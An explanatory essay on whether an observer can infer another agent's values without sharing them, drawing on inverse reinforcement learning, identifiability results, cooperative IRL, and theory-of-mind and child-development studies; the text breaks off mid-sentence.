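# Can an Agent Infer Another Agent's Values Without Sharing Them?

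## What counts as inferring a value and what counts as sharing it

Value inference is trying to work out what another agent cares about from what it does and says. Economists do it with records of purchases, historians do it with letters and decrees, and machine learning researchers have written algorithms that do it from recorded demonstrations. People also do it whenever they wonder why a friend turned down a job. All of this work is subject to a dispute about whether an agent can infer values while staying unmoved by them, or whether understanding them means adopting them, if only in imagination. Part of the dispute is about the words "infer" and "share", each of which has several distinct meanings.

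The observer is the agent that infers values, and the target is the agent whose values it infers. A value is something the target cares about for its own sake, and a belief is something the target takes to be true. Every choice the target makes reflects both, so the observer can easily mistake one for the other.

### Ana declines her leave

Ana, a nurse, declines her hospital's offer of paid leave. Perhaps she is devoted to her patients and believes the ward will be short-staffed without her. Perhaps she dislikes empty days at home and has company at work. Or perhaps she is under pressure from her employer, having seen colleagues lose good shifts after a holiday, and wants to keep hers.

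All three explanations fit Ana's refusal, but each would lead her to act differently in other circumstances. If the ward closed for repairs, devotion would give her no reason to stay, while dread of an empty flat would. If she was lonely, a friend's invitation to the coast would change her mind. If she felt pressured, she would accept as soon as a manager she trusted told her that there would be no consequences. In that case, her refusal came from a belief about the hospital, possibly a false one, and was no evidence that she loved nursing. The explanations can also mix. Her devotion could be real even if years of pressure produced it, though that is a question about where the value came from.

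Researchers who automate value inference describe someone like Ana with two functions, a policy and a reward function. A policy, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) defines it, gives the probability that the agent will select each action in any given situation. A reward function assigns each situation or action a number that represents how much the agent values it. Beliefs connect the two. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of two fields that infer preferences from choices, describes an agent that picks actions for their expected reward, given its beliefs about how each action will change its situation. Ana's policy might be to decline nine offers in ten when the ward is short-staffed and six in ten otherwise. Her reward function would assign numbers to a covered ward, a quiet flat and a displeased manager that make this pattern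 sensible given her beliefs. An observer can see at least part of the policy in what Ana does, but nobody can observe her reward function.

### Four things that inferring can mean

Prediction is the least demanding kind of inference. A colleague who has seen Ana refuse leave five years in a row can predict, without needing a view about why, that she will refuse again. Rawat and Rust describe the automated version, imitation learning, in which a program learns a person's decision rule from examples without assuming that the choices are rational or trying to recover a preference behind them.

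This kind of prediction works only for conditions that the record of past behaviour covers. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour cannot show what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish consumers want from their cars and used those estimates to compute how the market would behave at tax rates outside the historical record. The forecasts can be only as accurate as the estimated preferences, so here the observer needs some account of what people want in order to predict what they will do.

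Stating what Ana values is a different task, and the algorithms aim for slightly less than that. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the objective as finding a reward function whose best policy produces behaviour identical or sufficiently similar to the target's. A reward function can meet that objective and still be wrong about Ana. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) explains that even if an observer knew a target's policy and how the target turns rewards into choices, a whole set of reward functions would still fit. As long as the ward stays open and no friend calls, that set can include both a reward function based on devotion and one based on dread of the flat.

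*Supervised Reward Inference* uses another test, acting on the inferred reward function and scoring the results by the true one. For Ana, this would mean letting the observer draw up her rota for a year and then scoring the results by her own values. The test works well in experiments where the researchers know the true reward function, but we have no such function for Ana.

Suppose next that Ana says she will not let her patients down. The observer can now state her value in her own words, but may still not know what she would think of a nurse who goes home on time after a careful handover, or of one who lies to a dying man about his chances. Applying a value to new cases as its holder would is harder than repeating it. The philosopher Julius Kovesi held a similar view about concepts in general. *Julius Kovesi on concepts and moral philosophy*, from the Australian applied ethics association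 AAPAE, explains his view that a correct list of examples does not settle what would make a further example genuine. To settle that, one has to know why people have the concept. For example, a digital book is still a book, even though it has little in common with a paper one.

Finally, the observer may want to understand why devotion seems worth having to Ana, and what she finds in it that outweighs a week of sleep. Karsten Stueber's *Empathy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of school shooters who leave manifestos. Readers can list the shooters' motives, and can add that isolated or depressed people sometimes act this way, without grasping how those motives could be anyone's reasons for the act. Ana is far easier to understand, but a colleague who can report her devotion and still finds it baffling lacks the same kind of understanding.

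### Five things that sharing can mean

An observer shares Ana's value in the full sense by adopting it. The value begins to motivate the observer, who starts turning down leave for the patients' sake.

Simulation is more like borrowing a value. The observer imagines caring about the patients and believing that the ward is short of staff, then uses his own mind to work out what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the idea with Frank, who stands outside the Central Café, wants a beer and decides to go in. Someone who imagines having Frank's desire and belief also decides to go in, but only in imagination, and stays put. Simulation theorists call this taking the decision-making mechanism "off-line". Stueber adds that a person who takes another's perspective has to quarantine any of his own attitudes that the other lacks,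 and remains aware throughout that the two of them differ. Emotional contagion lacks that awareness. When panic spreads through a crowd, each person feels it as his own.

A teacher who stays late for his pupils has a value similar to Ana's, but its object is his pupils rather than her patients. The difference matters in practice because two nurses equally devoted to different wards will compete for the same relief nurse. Malbois (2023), in *What is Sympathy?*, draws a comparable distinction for emotions. Alma and her friend Julia are both sad because Alma's grandmother has died, but Alma's sadness is about losing her grandmother and Julia's is about her friend's loss.

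Observer and target may share only a standard of rationality, roughly the expectation that people choose what serves their ends as they see them. Every inverse reinforcement learning algorithm needs some version of this standard. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* calls it a model of behaviour, meaning the assumed link from reward to policy, which the algorithm inverts to infer reward from behaviour. In one popular model, the target always takes the best action available, while in others it is only more likely to take better actions. The observer has to ascribe the standard to the target but need not follow it. A meticulous observer can model a careless Ana if someone supplies the right description of her carelessness.

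An agent can also grasp the point of the concept Ana uses. She might call a colleague who goes on holiday in the flu season "disloyal". This is a thick concept, which seems to describe and evaluate at once, as "cruel" and "selfish" do. Someone can understand such a concept and still reject the value in it. Pekka Väyrynen notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* that many people know what "chaste" and "lewd" mean but reject the sexual morality that the words normally convey.

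Philippa Foot argued that description and evaluation are more closely linked. She thought that anyone who agrees that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also agree that it is rude, and that calling it rude condemns it. A common reply applies the same inference to "lewd" and objects that a person can agree that something is an overt sexual display without condemning it. Väyrynen finds it unclear whether this defeats Foot, since a dried plum is a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. On either view, a person who refuses to call something lewd still understands what people who use the word are objecting to.

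### Cognitive empathy and sympathy

The everyday word "empathy" covers both knowing what someone feels, which is cognitive empathy, and caring about it. Stueber observes that "cognitive empathy" often refers to any way of finding out another's state of mind, so someone who infers from a diagnosis of depression that a patient is sad has exercised it. Sympathy is concern for another's good. In Stephen Darwall's definition, which Malbois quotes, it responds to an apparent threat to someone's wellbeing and involves concern for that person "for his sake". Malbois gives the example of a friend about to go wingsuit flying, where someone who empathises may feel the friend's thrill and someone who sympathises may be very worried.

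A person can understand what someone values without feeling sympathy for them, and can feel sympathy without understanding. A manager who wants the ward staffed cheaply may know exactly what moves Ana, and mention a frail patient just before asking about her leave, without caring about Ana at all. Ana's sister may feel deep sympathy for her but wrongly believe that the hospital is bullying her, when Ana is content. Even if the sister had the facts right, her sympathy would not amount to sharing Ana's value, because she is concerned for Ana rather than for the patients, and may well want Ana to take the week off.

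Shared feeling does not reliably link inferring a value with sharing it. On Stueber's account, sympathy may not require a matching emotion, since a detached recognition that someone is in need might be enough. Conversely, some people feel another's distress so strongly that they can attend only to their own.

In his 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky based an argument about artificial minds on a similar distinction. He wrote that humans predict one another by making their own brains behave like the other person's, and that they also wince when others wince. He thought an artificial agent needed neither habit. It could treat a person's mind as "a hypothesis like any other hypothesis, just a little bigger". His example is an agent that wants only paperclips and studies human reactions to get help making them.

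Yudkowsky uses "sympathy" to include feeling what another feels, which Malbois would class as empathy, but Yudkowsky's conclusion holds under either term. His argument is about what is possible, has no experiment behind it, and is most persuasive for prediction. The essay does not address whether the paperclip agent could also tell which new cases Ana would count as letting a patient down.

### How the answer changes with the question

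The observer can clearly infer Ana's value without sharing it, if that means predicting her choices without adopting her value. Software does the equivalent on a large scale. Routing programs don't get tired on hills, but Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' preferences, including how they trade distance against hills and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

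If the question is whether an observer can state Ana's value without sharing any standard of rationality with her, the answer is probably no. If she had answered the leave form by tossing a coin, her refusal would not be evidence of what she values. An observer who infers a value from her refusal has already assumed that she chooses for reasons, or knows how far she falls short of doing so.

If Kovesi is right, applying Ana's value to new cases probably requires understanding its point. It is less clear that it requires adopting the value. A colleague who thinks her devotion is foolish might still judge every new case as she would, just as an unbeliever can learn what counts as blasphemy.

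The sharpest disagreement is over whether anyone can see why the value matters to Ana without simulating it. Stueber holds that recognising someone's beliefs and desires as reasons requires the practical ability to re-enact that person's thoughts in one's own mind. Yudkowsky's direct modeller doesn't re-enact thoughts, so it would have to see why the value matters in some other way, if it can. Having a similar value with a different object helps somewhat, but it can mislead. The teacher is drawn to his work by people who depend on him, so he may assume Ana has the same motive when she is staying at work to avoid her empty flat.

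### Four positions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour and an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. An observer using IRL needs that assumption and a record of Ana's choices, but does not need to hold any of her values.

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Theory-theorists hold that people do this by applying a tacit psychological theory. On this view, an observer treats Ana's devotion as a fact about her, much as they might treat her height.

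Simulation theorists hold that people understand others less by applying a theory of how minds work than by using their own minds to imagine having the other person's beliefs and aims. On this view, an ordinary way to find out what someone values is to share those values temporarily, without adopting them.

Hermeneutics began as the theory of how to interpret texts, and its philosophers hold that the meaning of an action, like that of a text, depends on the culture around it. On this view, an observer understands Ana by learning what nursing, duty and leave mean where she lives. An observer too far removed from that culture may misread her, no matter how many of her choices he has recorded.

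These positions disagree about whether the observer needs an assumption about rationality, a psychological theory, a mind sufficiently like Ana's, or a good knowledge of her culture. They also disagree about the role of imagination. By Stueber's account, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued that empathy can help suggest explanations but not justify them, which he thought required law-like regularities. Stueber gives empathy a role in both.

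IRL researchers and hermeneutic interpreters also disagree about what would count as success. IRL researchers mostly ask whether the inferred reward function reproduces the target's behaviour or serves the target well. Wilhelm Dilthey, a founder of the hermeneutic view of the human sciences, had a different aim when he wrote that "we explain nature, but understand the life of the soul". If an observer correctly predicted Ana's next ten answers, most IRL researchers would be satisfied, but an interpreter in Dilthey's tradition could still ask what the refusals meant to her.

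## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring values from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning gives the strongest reason to think that an observer can infer an agent's values without sharing them. The observer can write down every step of the inference without having to include his own values. He needs a description of the situations the agent faces, a rule that links reward to choice, and a list of the reward functions the agent might have.

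### A decision problem with the reward missing

The description is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing world. It has a set of states and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action taken in one state will lead to another, and they depend only on the present state and action. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much value a reward loses for each step of delay. The last component is the reward function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies it, and the computer searches for a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

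In Ana's case, the states might record whether the ward is short-staffed and whether she has plans at home, and the actions would be accepting and declining leave. The transition probabilities would include the chance that the hospital finds cover. An observer can learn most of this from rotas and calendars, but the reward isn't recorded anywhere.

Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, quote the task as the computer scientist Stuart Russell first framed it. The observer starts with measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, adding its sensory inputs and a model of its environment where he needs them and has them. He must then determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They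 assumed that the target behaves optimally and worked out which reward functions would make its policy the best one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, and P_π and P_a hold the transition probabilities under the target's policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the target can expect from each state if she keeps to her policy. The inequality therefore means that departing from the policy once, by taking a, never increases that expected reward. Each choice the observer sees rules out the rewards under which a different choice would have been better for Ana.

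Real people slip, and under this condition a single slip would rule out the true reward. Most practical methods therefore let the target make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The usual rule is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including both immediate and later rewards, and the sum runs over all available actions. When β is 0 the target chooses at random, and when β is very large she almost always takes the best action. Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe β as the level of rationality that the observer attributes to the target. The model's main theoretical attraction, they note, is that it has the most entropy, or uncertainty, of all distributions with a given average value. It therefore builds in as little as possible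 beyond that average.

Bayes' rule then turns choices into beliefs about rewards:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R)

The observer starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function R. He multiplies each prior by the probability that a target with that reward would have made the choices he saw, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### Ana's odds

Ana might decline leave because she is devoted to her patients or because she dislikes empty days. If β is 1 and declining ordinary leave is worth 2 more to her than accepting it under either explanation, the probability that she declines is exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88. Since her refusal is equally likely under both explanations, observing it doesn't change the odds between them, and neither would observing five refusals in five years.

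Now the hospital offers her leave in the same week as a trip with friends that she would enjoy. Suppose that if she is devoted, declining is still worth 2 more than accepting, so she declines with probability 0.88. If she only dislikes empty days, the trip fills the week, so accepting is worth 2 more and she declines with probability 0.12. She declines, so an observer who began with even odds multiplies them by 0.88 / 0.12 and arrives at about 7.4 to 1 in favour of devotion. If she had accepted, the odds would have been about 7.4 to 1 against devotion.

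This calculation does not depend on whether the observer admires devoted nurses or thinks they should rest more. His prior may reflect his prejudices, but evidence can outweigh it. If he starts with odds of 4 to 1 against devotion, one refusal of the trip raises his probability of devotion to about 65 per cent, and a second, independent refusal raises it above 90 per cent.

His assumptions about Ana's rationality matter more. With β at 0.5, the same refusal moves even odds only to 2.7 to 1, and with β at 2 it moves them to about 55 to 1. He also has to consider the right explanations. Ana would decline the trip as readily under pressure from her employer as out of devotion, and an observer who never considered pressure would grow more and more confident that she is devoted. A trusted manager's assurance would help him tell the two apart, but it works by changing what Ana believes, so he would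 have to model her beliefs as well as her reward.

### Using an inferred reward without adopting it

The observer ends up with a list of reward functions and a probability for each. Using this list doesn't require caring about the patients. A rota program could use it to give Ana the shifts she would choose, and a manager who wants the ward staffed cheaply could use it to keep her at work.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use coffee to illustrate the difference between inferring a desire and adopting it. A robot could infer from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". They instead give the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. They model this as a two-player game in which only the human knows the reward function, each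 player sees what the other does, and both receive the human's reward. The robot's estimate of that reward changes as the game goes on, but its objective stays the same.

The designer chooses this objective and adds it to the inference, and could attach a different one to the same estimate, as Yudkowsky imagined with his paperclip agent. The robot's position is structurally closer to sympathy than to adoption. It works to get coffee to the human but has no use for coffee itself, much as Ana's sister can want things to go well for Ana without caring about the ward.

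Sharing a payoff also gives the human a reason to teach. In an example from the same paper, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, the human working alone does best with two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely and interprets her choice as ordinary expert behaviour, it concludes that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. Making one of each would have lost her 0.04 on her own items, but the robot would have inferred that she was close to indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

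Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as though no robot were watching is, in general, not the human's best policy in such games. Ordinary IRL assumes the human acts this way, so it can misread a person who is trying to be understood. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve the game that doesn't require the human to be fully rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human taught, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching and obtained more reward for her as a result. These results depend on the human expecting the robot to work for her, whereas Ana has no such reason to teach a manager who wants cheap cover.

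Cooperation does not identify the true reward function either. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the cooperative game takes place in a single environment, where several reward functions can still fit everything the human does.

### What a perfectly rational target leaves undetermined

Even if Ana never makes a mistake and the observer knows her whole policy, more than one reward function fits it. Amin and Singh begin with two simple reasons. First, a constant reward fits whatever she does, because any behaviour is optimal when every state is worth the same. Second, if a reward function fits, it still fits after every reward is multiplied by the same positive constant or increased by the same amount. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare this rescaling to counting in dollars or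 in cents, and regard it as a matter of notation.

Under the Boltzmann model, a nurse who valued everything equally would accept leave about half the time, so a long run of refusals is evidence against a constant reward. Her choices still don't reveal the scale of her values, because only the product of β and value affects them. A nurse who cares twice as much about her patients behaves exactly like one who is twice as consistent. Without some further assumption, we therefore can't infer from their choices that Ana cares more about her patients than a colleague does about his. Values are even harder to infer when the target's mistakes are systematic.

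Potential shaping is more serious because it can change what Ana seems to value. The observer assigns each state a number, called its potential. For every move, he adds the discounted potential of the state she enters to the reward and subtracts the potential of the state she leaves. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the potential is 10 for the ward and 0 for home, going to the ward adds 9 to her reward, each further day there subtracts 1, and going home subtracts 10. If she goes in one day and home the next, the discounted changes total 9 − (0.9 × 10), which is 0. If she stays a second day, they total 9 − 0.9 − 8.1, which is also 0. Over an unlimited future, they total 0 on every route that starts from home, so they never alter a choice. Yet the new reward function seems to describe someone who loves arriving at work and hates leaving it.

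Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the complete set of rewards that fit one policy. They used a version of the Boltzmann model in which the target also gains a little from varying her actions. For any long-run values v that the observer cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward function f reproduces the policy π:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

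T gives the transition probabilities, and λ is 1/β. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only one independent number per state, since the two probabilities must add up to 1, so ten numbers remain free. Cao and colleagues trace this gap to a confusion between an action's immediate reward and the value of where it leads. Ana may decline leave because she likes the shift itself, or because of what she expects to follow from working it.

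### How far varied environments help

The observer can close much of this gap by watching the target in other environments. Suppose the ward shuts for repairs, so that setting off for work only leads back home. If Ana earned 9 for setting off, she would walk to the locked door every morning. If she stays in bed instead, the observer can discard that reward function. He could still keep the 9 by attaching it to her arrival rather than to setting off. Cao and colleagues, citing earlier work by Ng, note that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. The results below rule it out by assuming that the reward depends only on the state or on the state and the action.

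Amin and Singh show that an observer who can change the environment at will, as a psychologist rebuilds a maze for a mouse, can recover the reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant. The number of experiments he needs grows only logarithmically. An observer restricted to a fixed set of environments may not be able to recover that much. But if he always picks the environment he expects to be most informative, he learns nearly as much, to within a logarithmic factor, as he could from the best selection in that set. Cao and colleagues show that two environments, or two discount rates, are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided that they differ sufficiently.

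In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for whether two environments differ enough for an observer to identify the reward. The observer arranges the transition probabilities and discount rates of both environments in one matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent constraints it contains. With n states, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In practice, the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also derive a condition for approximate data.

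They found that the reward function stays unidentifiable, however many targets the observer watches, if the environment contains a feature that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. Ana may hate winter, but if winter comes whatever she does, her hatred of it lowers the value of all her options equally and affects none of her choices. An observer can therefore predict whether she will take leave without knowing how she feels about winter. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a partly identified reward still yields the best policy in a new environment. But the missing information matters to someone who wants to know how well Ana's life is going, or whether she would like a job in a warmer country.

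These theorems also require the agent to have the same reward function in every environment. Researchers can guarantee this for a simulated agent, but a nurse who spends six months away from a closed ward may come back caring about different things, in which case the two sets of choices don't reflect a single set of values.

Another way to narrow the candidates is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features chosen in advance. Rolland and colleagues show that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. The weights are also easy to interpret, but whoever chooses the features limits which values the method can attribute to the target.

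### Two cultural groups in a kitchen game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried the method on people. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Players had a minute to cook and deliver as many onion soups as they could. Each participant played on the left of the kitchen, where the onions were close to the stove. The player on the right, who had to walk further, was a bot, but participants did not know this. Participants could help the other player by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two sides, but doing so used up time. The bot called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

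In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers cut that round's play into 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when he put it down. The player gave the onion away in 476 of them. An IRL program then adjusted a reward function for each group until an agent trained on it behaved much like that group. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot counts as 1, the other player having an onion counted as 0.27 in the reward function learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants.

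The researchers then placed the trained agents in six new kitchens without further training. In each, the agent with the Latino group's reward valued sharing more, relative to cooking, than the other agent did. They also tested the agents in a donation game, in which an agent with a regular income decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. The agent with the Latino group's reward gave more often. The donation game is weaker evidence of transfer than the kitchens, because the researchers themselves translated "onion" into "resource" and had no data on how people from either group play the game.

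Interpreting these numbers as cultural differences also requires caution. The gap between the groups is less than half the standard deviation within either group, so the learned rewards describe averages and are a poor guide to any one player. Women made up 78 per cent of the White group and 52 per cent of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues name gender and political leaning as other influences on sharing. They did not measure what players believed or intended. Someone may pass an onion out of kindness or in the hope of a favour later, and the 0.27 figure does not distinguish between these motives.

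The study is good evidence for the narrower claim that a program can infer different reward functions without favouring any of them. The same program inferred rewards from both groups and from two artificial data sets, one in which players always shared and one in which they never did. The researchers then separately decided to build agents that act on those rewards. That is adoption in the full sense, the opposite of what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted in their coffee example.

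### Learning what a value means and how much it weighs

A single number for sharing still leaves out how a person trades one value against another. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the problem in two. Its method first learns what each value means in a given setting, from examples of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. It then uses IRL to infer the weight each agent gives to each value.

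The weights matter because a person's choice can go against the value they rank highest. In the researchers' example, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the slower motorway. An observer who saw only this trip might conclude that the driver cared most about saving fuel.

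The researchers tested the method on two simulations. In the first, firefighters weigh professional caution against saving lives at any cost. The program recovered their weights to within about 0.002, and correctly predicted more than 99 per cent of the time which of two courses of action they would prefer. The second used part of Shanghai's road network, with drivers who weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but got some of the weights wrong. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The program's estimates were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so drivers who care about speed and drivers who care about fuel will mostly choose the same roads. Even for this driver, the program predicted preferences between randomly chosen routes with 95 per cent accuracy.

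Similarly, Ana's choices don't distinguish her devotion from her dislike of an empty flat while the ward stays open. To separate the driver's values, an observer would need roads that are fast but waste fuel, just as he needed the offer of a trip to learn more about Ana. The simulations also made the observer's task easier than it would be with people, because the researchers built the simulated agents to choose according to a weighted sum, and the program worked from their complete policies rather than a sample of their choices.

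It also relied on people meaning roughly the same thing by each value, and the researchers acknowledge that they may not. Some people understand fairness as balanced give and take, others as an equal division of the work, and a multicultural society may have no common meaning for the program to learn.

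## Theory of mind as a model of beliefs and desires

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the target knows the true state of her world, but Ana may not. She might think the ward is short of staff when it isn't, or that a manager will punish her when he won't. People allow for such mistakes whenever they explain one another's behaviour. They consider both what someone wanted and what she thought was happening, and they can attribute to her a desire they don't share and a belief they know is false.

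The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman explain this ability with the theory-theory. They think children gather evidence about people, form general principles about how minds work, and revise those principles when their predictions fail, much as scientists do. The principles are familiar: people look for what they want, they look where they think it is, and they are unhappy if they don't find it. An observer can apply these principles to someone whose desires he finds foolish or repellent, because they don't depend on his own desires. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, liken the theory-theory to "cold", or unemotional, cognition and its rival, simulation, to "hot" cognition, which draws on a person's own motives, though they add that neither is purely hot or cold.

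Children seem to acquire the theory in stages, learning to reason about desires before beliefs. Wellman and Woolley found in 1990 that children approaching three, once they knew what a character in a story wanted, could predict what he would do and how he would feel if he didn't get it. In the classic test of reasoning about beliefs, Sally leaves the room, Anne moves Sally's toy, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most children answer correctly at about four.

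### Crackers and broccoli

*Early Reasoning About Desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997) reports the best-known evidence that very young children can ascribe a desire they don't share. The study tested 81 children aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. Each child first tried goldfish crackers and raw broccoli, and 93 per cent preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both, showing delight at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli with about half of the children, and the reverse with the rest. She then held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" To choose correctly, the child had to remember her reactions and work out from them what she wanted.

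When the experimenter had liked the broccoli, 69 per cent of the 18-month-olds who gave her anything gave her broccoli. Of the eight 14-month-olds who responded in that condition, only one offered broccoli and seven offered crackers.

The numbers are small because 68 per cent of the younger group and 30 per cent of the older group gave the experimenter nothing. Most of the older group's success came from its older half. When the experimenter's taste differed from their own, 11 of the 12 oldest children chose correctly, while the 14 slightly younger children did no better than chance, with 7 correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some children of a year and a half can do this than that the ability appears at 18 months.

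Repacholi and Gopnik consider whether the children remembered which food made the experimenter smile and gave it to her only to see her smile again. They reply that the children found her disgust more entertaining than her pleasure, and that the younger children would also have given her that food if the aim were only to see her smile. The second reply is less convincing, since older children may have better memories.

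The children who succeeded did not come to like broccoli themselves. Only three of the 159 appeared to move towards it after seeing the experimenter enjoy it. They did not need to be generous either. Six of the 18-month-olds held out a cracker and then snatched it back, and they did this only when she wanted crackers. Repacholi and Gopnik take this as a sign that the children knew what she wanted and were reluctant to give it to her. If so, they had cognitive empathy but not much sympathy.

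*The Child as Econometrician* gives a more precise version of Repacholi and Gopnik's explanation for the change with age, in which children treat a conflict between two people's desires as evidence that preferences differ. A 14-month-old who offers crackers to someone who prefers broccoli may be reasoning well from the assumption that everyone likes the same things, and may not yet have seen enough counterexamples to drop it.

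### Doubts about the age and about what children understand

Parents report this understanding at a later age. Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021), in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, asked parents whether their child understood that other people sometimes have different desires, such as a taste for broccoli. From the answers, they estimated that half of children understand this at 28 to 29 months and three quarters at 32 to 33 months. Parents can easily miss an ability that an experiment detects, but a gap of ten months is a reason not to rely on the earlier age.

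Even much older children find it hard to act on a desire that conflicts with their own. In *Preschoolers’ understanding of others’ desires* (Atance, Belanger and Meltzoff, 2010), children had to choose a gift for their mother, who wanted something different from what they wanted. Three- and four-year-olds did worse than five-year-olds, and all three age groups did better once they had got what they wanted themselves. An observer's own values can therefore interfere with the task even if they aren't part of the theory he applies.

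Some psychologists doubt that the youngest children have a concept of desire. In their view, as Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) describe it, children under four understand that some things are objectively desirable, but not that a thing can be desirable to one person and undesirable to another. Such a toddler could still hand over the broccoli if she took it to be the right food for this particular adult. These psychologists expect children to understand subjective desires and false beliefs at about the same age. Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues tested this in *Children Understand Subjective (Undesirable) Desires Before they Understand Subjective (False) Beliefs*, using wicked desires, which a child can't easily mistake for objectively good ones. They concluded that children do understand subjective desires before false beliefs.

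Claims that infants understand false beliefs have held up less well. An influential experiment by Southgate, Senju and Csibra seemed to show that 25-month-olds anticipate where a person with a false belief will search, by looking there first. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* did not reproduce the result. The children also failed to anticipate actions that involved no false belief, so the replication doesn't show that they can't understand false beliefs either. *Actions do not speak louder than words* reports a failed replication of another well-known task, in which an adult refers to one of two boxes without knowing that someone has swapped their contents. Most two-year-olds chose the box she referred to, whether her belief about the contents was true or false. Neither replication used the food task, but both weaken the case that children have the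 full belief-and-desire theory before they can talk about it.

### Inverting a planner

A theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions can also be used to infer beliefs and desires from actions. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) expressed this inference as a calculation, which they call Bayesian theory of mind, and compared its results with people's judgements.

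In one example, a campus has two parking spots for food trucks and three trucks that use them, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, so at least one is always missing. A hungry student sees the Korean truck from his office door. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck would be there, even though it never appears in the scene.

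The calculation starts with a model of how the student would behave if the observer already knew his mind. It has three parts.

- Perception: the student notices whatever is in his line of sight.
- Belief: he combines what he sees with what he believed before, using Bayes' rule.
- Planning: he weighs how much he would enjoy each truck against the effort of walking there. As in the Boltzmann model, he usually takes the best action but sometimes slips.

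This is a partially observable Markov decision process, which differs from the ordinary kind in that the agent must act on beliefs about the state of the world because he cannot see all of it. The observer then asks which combination of beliefs and desires would best explain the walk he saw. For a single action A, the rule is

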